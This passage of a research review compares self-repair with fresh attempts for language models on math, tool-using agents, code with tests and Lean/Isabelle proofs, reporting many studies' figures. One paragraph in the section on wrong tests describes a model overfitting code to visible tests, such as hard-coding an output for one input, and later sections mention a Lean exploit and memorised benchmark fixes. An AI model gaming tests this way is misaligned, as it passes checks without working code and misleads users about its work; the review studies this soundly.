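D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also made their small model reconsider every solution, by asking again with the words "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6% over 320,000 pairs of answers. The second pass fixed 50,574 wrong answers and broke 23,500 right ones, so the repair and damage rates were both about 23%. By the break-even rule from the first section, equal rates help only a model that is wrong more than half the time, as this one was.

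Repeated rounds of revision soon stop helping stronger reasoning models. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) prompted QwQ and a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 to revise their answers up to 40 times. The R1 version improved until it had used about 10,000 tokens and then levelled off. A set of independent solutions was much more likely to include a right answer than a series of revisions using the same number of tokens.

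*Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) seems to report the opposite. On MATH500, one longer solution from a reasoning model used tokens more efficiently than a majority vote over short ones. But the token limits started at 1,024, where many solutions would still be unfinished, so some of the extra length probably went into completing a first answer. The short solutions could also reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster because they ran in parallel.

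Revised answers can be used as training data, but revision can make right answers wrong as well as fix wrong ones. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), one round of revision by Gemma 3 4B fixed 27 of 41 wrong answers to logic puzzles and made 12 of 59 right answers wrong. The method was much less effective for a 1-billion-parameter model.

### Agents that practise recovery

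An agent acts through tools, for example by searching a database or changing a booking, and a tool can fail even when the agent uses it correctly. Some actions can't be undone, so the agent can't always start again, which makes recovery more important here than in a mathematics problem.

In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 557 simulated services and injected realistic tool failures into them. Nine models attempted the tasks, and an analysing model compared successful with failed runs to write general rules for recovery. The team then trained Qwen3-8B in two stages.

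First, they restored a failed run to the moment before its first mistake, showed the model the relevant rule, and let it continue. If it completed the task, they deleted the rule and used the run as a training example, so that the model would learn to recover without it. Other examples restarted the task from the beginning or included a correction from a simulated user. In the second stage, the model practised by reinforcement learning while some of the tools failed. It also learned to favour actions to which it would have given a higher probability if shown the rule.

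| | Average over five tool-use benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.2 |
| With Reflexion prompting | 44.7 |
| Agent-R (trained on repaired runs) | 40.1 |
| Agent-World (trained in simulated services) | 53.6 |
| Agent-Reflex | 58.6 |

The 14-point lead over Reflexion overstates the value of learning to reflect, because the Reflexion agent was not trained. Agent-World, which was trained extensively on tool use but not specifically on recovering from errors, trails by only 5 points. Agent-R did no better than the untrained model, but that result comes from a rerun by Dong and colleagues, not from Agent-R's developers.

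The best evidence for the recovery lessons is a test that left out the training examples that continue from just before a mistake. Without them, the score with unreliable tools and users fell from 45.9 to 41.3 on one benchmark and from 12.3 to 8.9 on another. These scores measure completed tasks, so the agent may have learned to make fewer mistakes as well as to recover from them.

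## Repairing code with test results at equal cost

An agent can always discard a program that fails its tests and write another, whereas it may not be able to undo a change to the wrong booking. The natural baseline for code repair is therefore sampling new programs with the same amount of compute, but early studies mostly compared repair with a single attempt.

### Self-Debugging

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) made one of the strongest early cases for repair. In its method, the model writes a program, explains it, and then receives feedback on whether the program is correct. The feedback comes from tests if there are any, and otherwise from the model itself. The model keeps revising the program until it is judged correct or the model reaches a fixed number of turns. The paper compares the explanation step to "rubber duck debugging", in which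 a programmer finds a bug by explaining the code line by line to a toy duck.

In one example from their prompts, the task is to find customers who have both an order marked "On Road" and one marked "Shipped". The first query selects customers with either kind of order, and explaining it in words exposes the difference between "either" and "both". The second query looks for single orders marked both ways, so it returns an empty table. The third finds the two groups of customers separately and keeps those who appear in both.

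On Spider, a benchmark of such queries that supplies no tests, accuracy rose by 2% to 3%, and by 9% on the hardest queries. It rose by up to 12% on MBPP and in translating C++ programs into Python, where tests were available. Some of the gain in translation may not come from debugging, since asking the model to explain code without debugging it improved accuracy by 2% to 3%. The translation prompts contained all ten tests for each problem, and the model revised only programs that failed one, so revision could not break a correct program, as with oracle feedback.

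Chen and colleagues also report that Self-Debugging could match or beat baselines that generated more than ten times as many programs. This efficiency comparison counts only candidate programs, but each debugging turn can also require the model to write an explanation and a verdict.

### Counting every program

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) counted every program sampled during repair toward repair's total number of samples. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama, an open 13-billion-parameter model, on HumanEval and on 300 randomly chosen APPS problems.

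1. The model writes *n* independent drafts, and the system runs each on the full set of tests.
2. If none passes, the model sees each draft with its error message and writes a short explanation of the fault.
3. The model writes a repaired program from the draft, the error message and the explanation. It carries out steps 2 and 3 *m* times for each draft.

They call the result a repair tree because the drafts branch into explanations and the explanations into repaired programs. A tree contains n + n·m programs, so they compared its pass rate with pass@k for the same number of fresh programs.

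For GPT-4 on APPS, ten drafts with one repair each make 20 programs, and this tree's pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. Two drafts with ten repairs each make 22 programs, and this tree did worse than 22 fresh ones, at 0.97 times their pass rate. (These are ratios. If 20 fresh programs solved 60% of the problems, the better tree would solve 63%.)

The number of drafts matters more than the number of repairs because a repair keeps its draft's approach. Suppose 20% of wrong drafts are close enough to a solution to be fixable, and each attempt to repair one of these succeeds 30% of the time. With two wrong drafts and ten repairs each, the chance of at least one success is 35%, and most of the failures occur because neither draft was fixable. With ten wrong drafts and one repair each, the chance is 46%. More drafts also give the system more chances to produce a correct solution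 before any repair.

GPT-4's best result on APPS was 8% above the baseline, while GPT-3.5 gained slightly there, and only with the largest numbers of drafts. On HumanEval, Code Llama gained up to 10% and GPT-3.5 up to 3%. Olausson and colleagues found it hard to predict when repair would do better. On easier problems, a repair is more likely to succeed, but so is a fresh program.

Counting only programs leaves out the tokens the model generates to write explanations. Counting all generated tokens didn't change the overall trends. The experiments used the full set of tests both to guide repair and to judge the result, so they couldn't reveal wrong programs that passed the tests.

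#### Better explanations

To find out what was limiting repair, the same team had a stronger model write the explanations. Code Llama received them from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 received them from GPT-4. In every case, repair then beat both fresh attempts and ordinary self-repair at every budget, so the weaker models could fix many programs once they had a good explanation. These results don't show that the pairing is efficient, because the budget didn't count the stronger model's explanations.

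GPT-4 repaired programs more successfully when people explained the faults than when it used its own explanations. Sixteen participants explained the faults in 40 failing programs, with two people assigned to each program, and GPT-4 attempted 25 repairs from each explanation. The table gives the share of repairs that passed all the tests.

| Difficulty | GPT-4's explanation | Human explanation |
|---|---|---|
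| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 written by people. Among the explanations that seemed correct, people and GPT-4 suggested large changes about equally often (29% and 27%), so the gap probably comes more from accuracy than from the size of the suggested changes. People also sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did.

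### Real feedback against a placebo

Unlike a prompt for a fresh attempt, a repair prompt includes the failed program, a statement that it failed, and usually details of the failure. Several studies in 2026 used placebos to separate the effects of these elements.

In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests. After a failed first attempt, the model had up to eight retries and stopped when one passed. The table gives the share of the 378 problems solved.

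| What the model saw on each retry | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (First attempt only) | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| The task alone | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Its failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

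For the smallest model, test feedback seems to add 12 points over the first attempt alone, but it scores 6 points lower than fresh attempts. The real test output was never significantly better than the bare notice. Diagnosing the fault first gave the best score at 7 billion parameters, but its lead over fresh attempts was 0.8 points, well within chance, and it used 2.5 times as many output tokens.

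Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, a tendency to stay close to the failed program. When the models saw their previous program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% when they saw only the task. Adding two solved examples from other problems made no measurable difference, so a long prompt alone did not have this effect.

The penalty for seeing the failed program shrank as first-attempt accuracy rose, with a correlation of 0.96 over six configurations that included two DeepSeek models. Part of this trend arises because the penalty is measured as a share of all problems, while the models retry only the ones they failed, and stronger models fail fewer. As a share of failed problems, the penalty was 14% to 18% for the four weakest configurations, 11% for the larger DeepSeek model and 7% for the largest Qwen model, so it shrank with ability only at the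 top of this range.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on harder cases, where all eight of a model's earlier attempts at a problem had failed the public tests. There were 290 such pairs of model and problem. For each pair, the model made four more attempts under each of five conditions. An attempt counted as a success only if it also passed hidden tests.

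| What the model saw | Solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 26 |
| Its failed program and up to six failed tests | 26 |
| The failed tests without the program | 15 |
| Its failed program and the same number of generic requirements | 11 |
| Its failed program alone | 8 |

The content of the feedback mattered here, because repair solved more than twice as many problems with real test results as with generic text of the same shape. But this gain only offset the harm done by showing the failed program, and repair solved about as many problems as fresh attempts did. The selection of problems had, if anything, favoured repair, since eight earlier attempts had failed on each one. The benefit of real test results over generic text is also uncertain, because generic text did better in a separate sample of 60 pairs.

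İşcan's follow-up, *Form, Not Content?* (2026), tested whether models could use general lessons drawn from past errors. On 40 difficult problems, the model solved 10 when the prompt contained error patterns and 12 when it contained a placebo. With a small add-on trained on the lessons, the model solved 8 problems, the same number as without it. It solved 10 with a placebo add-on trained on errors assigned to the wrong tasks. These results give no sign of a benefit, but the counts are small and rely on public tests alone, so they don't show that the lessons are worthless.

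#### Larger models

Models this small may be unable to use feedback that a larger one could. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, tested a more targeted kind of repair on models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. The method, called fault localisation, uses tests to guess which line is wrong. Each line gets the score

suspicion = f / √(F·(f + p))

where F is the number of failing tests, f the number of failing tests that run the line, and p the number of passing tests that run it. If two tests fail, a line that both of them run and no passing test runs scores 1. If six passing tests also run it, the score drops to 0.5. The system deletes the most suspicious lines and has the model fill the gap.

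Across three models and 177 failing programs, 4.4% of these targeted edits succeeded, compared with 10.1% of fresh attempts and 1.1% of edits to a random part of the program. With 16 tries each, fresh attempts solved 40 problems that targeted edits missed, and targeted edits solved 3 that fresh attempts missed. In almost half of the targeted edits, the model restored exactly the code the system had deleted.

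An edit used about 22 tokens, against 371 for a whole program, but sixteen edits solved just 6.8% of the problems, fewer than a single fresh attempt. Editing trailed fresh attempts by even more with a fourth model, Mistral-Small-24B, while Gemma 4 showed no clear difference between the two. The models had no error message or explanation to work from, so Jha's experiment is better evidence about editing in place than about feedback.

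*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to reasoning models, testing independent solutions against a chain of up to eight in which the model sees one or all of its earlier solutions. On 167 competition problems from LiveCodeBench, independent solutions did better for Gemini 2.5 Flash and for two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, even when the chains included error messages from the public tests.

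They examined three possible reasons:

- **Selection.** The system chose the independent solution that passed the most tests, but normally returned the last solution in a chain. Applying the same selection to chains narrowed the gap without closing it.
- **Length of the prompt.** Up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code in front of each problem left Gemini's accuracy at 61% to 63%.
- **Lack of exploration.** Solutions in a chain were more alike than independent ones, and the models reasoned much less before writing them. In one chain, Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted the same program as its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts.

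Gu and colleagues therefore consider lack of exploration a main cause, which fits Verma's account of anchoring. However, they matched the methods by number of solutions, not amount of text, so chains may have used less compute because their reasoning was shorter. When the error messages also came from the private tests, chains caught up for Gemini and the 14-billion-parameter model, but not for the 7-billion one. Feedback from a complete set of tests can thus make repair competitive, but programmers seldom have such a set.

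#### Where feedback did better

Some comparisons favour repair over starting again. After training on test results, *RLEF*'s 70-billion-parameter model gained more from them than from independent attempts. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) also reports that feedback beat independent restarts when models wrote lists of rules for planning under uncertainty. The rules often fell just short of a required success rate on a single training case, and one edit could fix every case at once. Repair should work best on such near misses, although the benefit didn't appear with every model.

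In a small study of code repair, *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) found that targeted error reports helped in cases where generic or mismatched feedback changed the code without helping. The tasks were chosen partly by how they responded to feedback, so the results show that this can happen but not how often it does.

### Loops that break working programs

The comparisons so far mostly count a problem as solved if any attempt passes. That is fair if the system stops there, but some loops continue. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, measured what happens to a correct program when revision goes on. They gave Qwen2.5-7B faulty programs for 30 HumanEval problems and forced it to revise each one three times. These are the results over five runs per problem when the model saw up-to-date test results:

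| | After one revision | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct now | 82.0% | 67.3% | 69.3% |
| Correct at some point | 82.0% | 84.7% | 85.3% |

Of the 150 runs, 123 were correct after the first revision. The second revision fixed 4 of the 27 wrong programs and broke 26 of the 123 correct ones, a repair rate of 15% and a damage rate of 21%. Keeping accuracy at 82% would have required a repair rate more than four times the damage rate. With only a pass or fail verdict, accuracy stayed between 70% and 72%, so repeated revision doesn't always do harm.

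A second experiment tested the effect of outdated test results, since an agent can easily keep an old error report in its context after fixing the error. Gao and colleagues started from correct programs for 27 problems. They showed the model one of several reports and let it either revise the program once or leave it unchanged. The table gives the number of programs the model broke, out of 135.

| Report shown | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
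|---|---|---|
| Current test results | 5 | 4 |
| No results available | 0 | 10 |
| Neutral text as long as the outdated report | 2 | 17 |
| Results from an earlier, wrong version | 12 | 34 |

In one problem, the faulty program shifted letters by 12 places and the correct one shifted them by 4. Given the old report, the 7-billion-parameter model changed the 4 back to 12 in all five runs. The larger model did more damage overall, perhaps because it is more sensitive to its input. The difference between outdated and current results was statistically significant only for the larger model, and the neutral text accounts for part of that damage.

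Most of these losses are avoidable. Gao and colleagues replayed the forced revisions under different stopping rules. When the model alone decided when to stop, the final program was correct in 70.3% of runs. Requiring the program to pass the visible tests as well raised that to 77.8% and reduced the share of accepted programs that were wrong from 29.5% to 2.4%.

They then tried a stricter rule in live runs, keeping the last good version and accepting a change only if it passed a further set of tests. With the rule, the system broke none of 135 correct programs, compared with 13 without it, but repaired 93 of 135 wrong ones, compared with 100. Neither difference was statistically significant. They also tried such rules on 24 real bugs with four models, but only 27 of 1,152 runs ended in an accepted fix, too few to show whether the rules helped.

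### When the tests are wrong

All of these loops depend on their tests. Jha collected 488 wrong programs written by three models and found that 212 passed every test a user could see, so a repair loop would have left them alone. Visible tests gave usable information about where the fault was in only 44 cases, or 9%. To get enough cases for the main comparison, Jha had to use the hidden tests as well, so even that disappointing result relied on better tests than a real loop would have.

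A model could also overfit its program to the tests it sees, for example by returning 12 whenever the list is [5, 8, 7, 1] in the odd-numbers task. In İşcan's counts, fresh attempts passed the public tests on 42 problems and also passed the hidden tests on 26 of them (62%). Programs written after the model was shown the failed tests passed the public tests on 35 problems and also passed the hidden tests on 26 of them (74%). Seeing the tests therefore didn't make false acceptance more common in this sample, but the numbers are small, and a model under stronger pressure to pass might behave differently.

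Tests can also reject correct programs. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that developers long used to compare coding agents. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the 138.

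In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution with a different name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad. One problem is described as a missing root in a function that solves modular equations, but the tests also check fixes for two other issues with that function.

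OpenAI audited problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. A model that failed all of them could score at most 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%.

Some models solved such problems anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted. The parameter seemed to come from the software's release notes in its training data. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their official fixes. A program can therefore pass hidden tests because the answer was in the model's training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI now labels it flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

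SWE-bench Verified hides its tests from the model, so flaws in the tests distort scores but don't mislead the model while it repairs code. If a repair loop used the same tests, it would send correct programs back for rewriting, as Reflexion did when the tests the model wrote for itself were wrong.

### Agents that run tests as they work

A coding agent works on a whole repository and decides when to run code. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) measured the value of running code by comparing agents' performance with and without it. On 200 SWE-bench problems, half of them from the Verified set, Anthropic's Claude Code solved 63% without running code and 64% with no restrictions. Without running code, it used 56% fewer tokens and 48% less time. Across the commercial agents in the study, the average difference in solve rate was 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

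Memorization could explain part of this, since a model that has seen the official fix has less need to test its own. To rule that out, *To Run or Not to Run* repeated the experiment with OpenCode, an open-source agent, using a model whose training data ended before SWE-bench Verified appeared. The agent solved 10% of the problems either way. But the fixes were public before the benchmark was, so the model could still have seen them, and at 10% the agent may have been too weak to make use of test results. Still, the finding agrees with the experiment under Reflexion, in which encouraging or discouraging agents to write tests hardly changed how many problems they solved.

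More recent evidence is more favorable to continued testing. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) followed Qwen3.6-27B in SWE-agent, a program that lets a model run commands in a repository. After its fix first passed the tests it ran, the agent typically ran another 44 to 51 commands, which accounted for two thirds of the total cost. During that time, 24 failing fixes became correct and only 3 correct ones broke. Unlike the model that Gao and colleagues forced to revise, this agent could leave a good program alone, and it did so in more than half of the runs.

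Stopping at the first pass would have cut the cost by 60% but solved 5.4 points fewer problems. Waiting until the same fix had passed four times cut the cost by about a third and lost at most 0.6 points. When the tests are incomplete, a first pass is weak evidence that a fix is correct, and an agent that keeps looking may find a fault the tests missed.

It is less clear that the extra work is the best use of the money. SWE-agent solved 80.9% of one set of problems and 69.2% of another, while the simpler mini-SWE-agent solved 75.2% and 67.3% with the same model. SWE-agent cost 2.6 times as much, which would have paid for two fresh mini-SWE-agent attempts at every problem, with money left over for choosing between them.

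## Repairing formal proofs with a proof checker

A proof checker such as Lean or Isabelle practically never accepts an invalid proof, whereas tests can pass an incorrect program. This removes the limit that false acceptances place on the gains from repeated attempts, even for a weak generator.

A proof checker's reliable feedback should favour repair. But it also makes fresh attempts a hard baseline to beat, because a system can keep generating new proofs until one passes, with little risk of returning a wrong one.

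### What acceptance establishes

An accepted proof establishes that the formal statement follows from certain axioms and definitions, provided the proof has no gaps. In an unfinished proof, a writer can type "sorry" in place of a missing part, and Lean accepts the file with a warning. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, found that their script had missed some of these warnings. When they corrected it, 224 of 3,197 apparent successes turned out to be incomplete.

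Extra axioms are another danger. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a very short "proof" that Lean marked as correct. It exploited a mismatch between the logical definition and the compiled version of a function that extracts part of a text. By definition, a piece taken from far beyond the end is empty, but the compiled program returned the whole text. Together, these results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction.

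The fault was outside Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs. The trick needed a command that makes Lean trust compiled code as well. Lean records that trust as an additional axiom, so anyone who lists the theorem's axioms will see it. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

No checker can verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, report that people inspected a sample of unsolved problems from an existing Lean training set and found that more than 80% were wrongly translated. Such errors are more common among unsolved problems because false statements can't be proved. The team's own translation model produced acceptable versions of 228 of 300 competition problems, compared with 161 for an earlier model.

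If translating a statement into formal language makes it false, the model cannot repair the proof, however many error messages it receives. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks students' proofs with Lean and translates each formal step back into ordinary language, so that students can see whether it matches what they meant.

### What an error message contains

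An error message usually gives a position in the proof and the reason the checker rejected it, such as an unknown name or an expression of the wrong type. *Baldur* (First, Rabe and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Isabelle. The theorem to prove is that, for a function *f* with f(0) = 0 and f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), applying *f* to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each term and then adding.

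The model tried induction, adding the terms one at a time. Isabelle rejected line 1 with the error "Unable to figure out induct rule". Ordinary induction works only for a finite set of terms, and the theorem doesn't assume that the set is finite. The error locates the failure correctly, but the model has to work out that the infinite case needs separate treatment. In another attempt, the model used a rule that covers both cases and finished the proof in two lines.

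Isabelle's message also describes only the first error, so a model that fixes it may meet another one further down.

### Systems trained to repair proofs

First and colleagues trained one model to write whole proofs and another to repair them, both starting from the 8-billion-parameter version of Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematics. They trained the repair model on the proof-writing model's failures. Given the theorem, the failed proof and the error message, it learned to produce the human-written proof.

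On 6,336 theorems from Isabelle's libraries, sixteen fresh proofs per theorem solved 34.8%, while eight fresh proofs with one repair each solved 36.3%, a gain of about 95 theorems. A repair model trained without the error messages did no better than fresh attempts with the same amount of computation, so the gain depended on the messages. The gain was modest compared with that from showing the generator the lines before the theorem in its source file, which raised the score to 40.9% without any repair.

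Lin and colleagues trained larger models that reason at length before writing a Lean proof. In the reinforcement learning stage, half of the tasks were to write a new proof and half were to correct a failed one. After training, the model wrote a proof and could then correct it up to twice using Lean's messages. With 32 such attempts per problem, correction raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on MiniF2F from 88.1% to 90.4%. On PutnamBench, a set of 644 problems from a university competition, correction raised the number solved from 43 to 57.

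An attempt with two corrections can contain three proofs, so these comparisons favour correction. Lin and colleagues also report MiniF2F scores for larger numbers of attempts, which allows a stricter comparison. In each comparison in the table below, the fresh attempts include at least a third more proofs than the attempts with correction. Scores are in per cent.

| Proofs per problem: with correction (at most) / fresh only | 32B, with correction | 32B, fresh only | 8B, with correction | 8B, fresh only |
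|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 / 128 | 90.4 | 90.5 | 86.7 | 86.5 |
| 192 / 256 | 91.4 | 91.0 | 86.9 | 87.0 |
| 384 / 512 | 91.9 | 91.6 | 87.4 | 87.4 |
| 768 / 1,024 | 92.3 | 91.8 | 88.0 | 87.9 |
| 1,536 / 2,048 | 92.4 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| 3,072 / 4,096 | 92.6 | 92.2 | 89.3 | 89.3 |

The smaller model did equally well with or without correction. The larger one usually gained 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points from correction, or about one problem out of 244. So correction needed somewhat fewer proofs for the same result. It probably reduced the number of tokens by more, because an attempt with corrections could use at most 40,000 tokens in total, while a single fresh proof could use 30,000.

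The best evidence for repair comes from a longer version of the loop, which allowed up to five corrections and 128,000 tokens. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved 92.7% of MiniF2F on average, slightly more than the 92.2% solved with 8,192 fresh attempts. Counting corrections, the 32 attempts produced at most 192 proofs per problem. The score dropped significantly when Lin and colleagues removed the error messages from the same loop, though some of the gain may come from the extra room for reasoning.

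### Showing a model its own failed proof

Li and Li tested in October 2026 whether ordinary prompting gives the same benefit. They used Qwen3.6-27B, a general model run with extended reasoning off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which is specialised in Lean. Qwen attempted 167 MiniF2F problems that earlier attempts had rarely solved, and DeepSeek attempted 137 of them.

For each model and problem, the experiment used the same failed proof and error message throughout, but varied what the prompt contained. Every prompt asked for a correct, complete proof, and all but the first also mentioned that an earlier attempt had failed. Each model made four independent attempts with every prompt. The checker attached each new proof to the original statement, so a model couldn't succeed by proving an easier theorem. The table counts the problems solved at least once.

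| What else the model saw | Qwen, of 167 | DeepSeek, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain retry) | 45 | 34 |
| Only the notice of failure | 33 | 35 |
| Its failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Its failed proof and the error message | 40 | 12 |
| The error message alone | 41 | 30 |
| Its failed proof and a random error from another problem | 26 | 16 |
| Its failed proof and a similar error from another problem | 27 | 12 |
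| A random error from another problem, alone | 39 | 32 |
| A similar error from another problem, alone | 47 | 32 |
| Another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |

Each model did much worse when shown its own failed proof. For Qwen, adding the error message for that proof recovered most of the loss, while error messages from other problems helped much less. When the failed proof was not shown, the right message was no better than a wrong one. The message seems to have helped mainly by offsetting the harm from seeing the failed proof.

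Repair never beat a plain retry. Qwen solved five fewer problems with repair, which could easily be chance, and its individual attempts succeeded almost equally often, 106 times with the proof and message and 110 times without. DeepSeek solved 22 fewer problems with repair, a difference far too large to be chance.

Qwen was also very sensitive to wording. It solved only 15 problems when the prompt left out the request for a correct, complete proof, and 42 to 49 when Li and Li put random words before that request. A difference of ten problems between two prompts may therefore have little to do with feedback. The difference between 18 and 40 is harder to attribute to wording alone, although without that request, adding the error message to the failed proof raised Qwen's count only from 23 to 28.

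#### Copying

When Qwen was shown its failed proof and told that it had failed, it submitted the same proof again, changing at most comments and spacing, in 16.6% of attempts. DeepSeek did so in 60.8%. When the prompt instead contained a failed proof of another theorem, the models repeated their own earlier proof in only 0.6% and 1.6% of attempts, respectively. The harm therefore came from seeing their own failed proof, not just any failed proof. These results are consistent with anchoring, Verma's explanation for the similar losses in code repair.

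Copying wastes attempts, but it may not explain the whole drop in successful attempts. If copying had been the only harm and equally common on all problems, DeepSeek's successful attempts would have dropped from 92 to about 37, and Qwen's from 81 to about 68. Instead, DeepSeek's dropped to 25 and Qwen's to 36. Qwen must also have written worse proofs when it didn't copy, perhaps because it kept the faulty approach and changed only details. Li and Li don't claim that copying caused the drop.

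#### Obsolete syntax and renamed theorems

Most of Qwen's effect comes from an unusual group of 50 failed proofs that it fixed. The failed versions used syntax from Lean 3, an older version of the language, and Lean 4 rejects that syntax. In 48 of these cases, the error message included the obsolete keyword "begin".

| | Lean 3 proofs, 50 problems | Other proofs, 117 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 31 | 14 |
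| Only the notice of failure | 21 | 12 |
| Failed proof | 8 | 10 |
| Failed proof and error message | 25 | 15 |

Seeing Lean 3 code led Qwen to write more of it, and the message countered this effect. On the other 117 problems, Qwen copied its failed proofs about as often, but the changes in success were too small to distinguish from chance. The large recovery is mostly evidence that a message can correct one simple, widespread mistake.

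DeepSeek had a related difficulty with renamed theorems. For 18 of its problems, the message named a theorem that Lean's main library, Mathlib, had renamed since the 2024 version that DeepSeek's developers used to evaluate the model. The message flagged the old name as unknown but didn't give the new one, so it could help only if DeepSeek knew what to write instead. When DeepSeek saw its failed proof along with the message, it used the rejected name again in about 94% of attempts.

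### Sixty-four attempts

In a second experiment, Li and Li let the models continue for up to 64 attempts, with each new prompt containing the recent history. They used 11 problems per model and ran each method ten times on every problem. The history had a size limit, so prompts in the later rounds typically contained Qwen's last seven failures or DeepSeek's last 18. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a proof and, for fresh attempts, the estimated chance of success within 64 attempts.

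| | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempts | 62.8% | 75.3% |
| History of failed proofs | 22.7% | 24.5% |
| Failed proofs with their error messages | 44.5% | 24.5% |
| Failed proofs with similar errors from other problems | 20.9% | 22.7% |
| Error messages alone | 63.6% | 67.3% |
| Similar errors from other problems, alone | 57.3% | 81.8% |

Qwen again benefited from the correct messages when it could see its failed proofs. Obsolete Lean 3 syntax can't explain the benefit this time, since it accounted for fewer than 1% of the failures in these histories. DeepSeek again gained nothing from the correct messages. It did best with messages about other problems, but a stricter statistical test couldn't rule out that their advantage over the correct messages was due to chance.

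These estimates are very uncertain because they come from only eleven problems. Qwen's repair loop scored 18.3 points lower than fresh attempts, with a 95% interval from 41.8 points lower to 5.3 points higher. DeepSeek's scored 50.7 points lower, and the whole interval for that difference is below zero.

Comparing the two methods at equal numbers of attempts also favors repair, because it ignores the length of repair prompts, which include earlier failures. Qwen read about 9,100 tokens per repair and 115 per fresh attempt. With a budget of 200,000 tokens per run, counting both tokens read and tokens written, repair trailed fresh attempts by 25.9 points for Qwen and 73.5 for DeepSeek. When Li and Li counted only the tokens written, repair tied with fresh attempts for Qwen at a budget of 20,000 and trailed by 28.2 points for DeepSeek at 5,000. Reading a token usually costs less than writing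 one, so the fair comparison probably lies between these two ways of counting.

The experiments used difficult problems, simple prompts and two fairly small models. Qwen ran with its extended reasoning switched off, which may matter most, because reasoning about an error message before answering might help a model use it better. Four of Qwen's 11 problems had also been used to develop the prompts.

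### Why trained systems do better

Baldur and Goedel-Prover-V2 most likely gained from repair because of their training. Baldur's repair model learned to answer a failed proof with a correct one, and reinforcement learning gives no reward for submitting a failed proof again. In the RLEF experiments on code, feedback likewise gave almost no advantage before training and a clear one afterwards. Goedel-Prover-V2 did slightly worse without its earlier reasoning in the prompt, whereas Li and Li's models did far worse when the prompt included their earlier proofs.

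The balance between fresh starts and repairs also matters. Lin and colleagues' main system started afresh 32 times and corrected each proof at most twice, while Li and Li's longest runs followed one line of attempts for 64 rounds. In those runs, 25% of Qwen's repair runs had succeeded after four attempts, compared with an expected 24% for fresh attempts. After 16 attempts, repair had reached 36%, compared with 46% for fresh attempts. Olausson and colleagues had likewise found that, for code, writing many drafts and repairing each a few times worked better than writing a few drafts and repairing each many times. The length of the runs doesn't explain DeepSeek's poor repair results, because its repairs were already well behind fresh attempts after four attempts.

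Managing the prompt better may also help. Li and Li cite a 2026 study by Requena and colleagues in which refinement beat repeated single attempts. The models in that study were stronger, could search the library, and didn't have to reread every raw failure.

Another option is to keep the sound parts of a failed proof and discard the rest. Lin and colleagues used Lean to isolate the part of the goal that a failed proof left open, asked the model to prove only that part, and put the result back into the original proof. At the same average budget, this raised the share of MiniF2F problems solved by 1 to 2 percentage points. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) describes a system that first runs Goedel-Prover-V2 with its corrections and, if no direct proof passes, splits the theorem into smaller ones.

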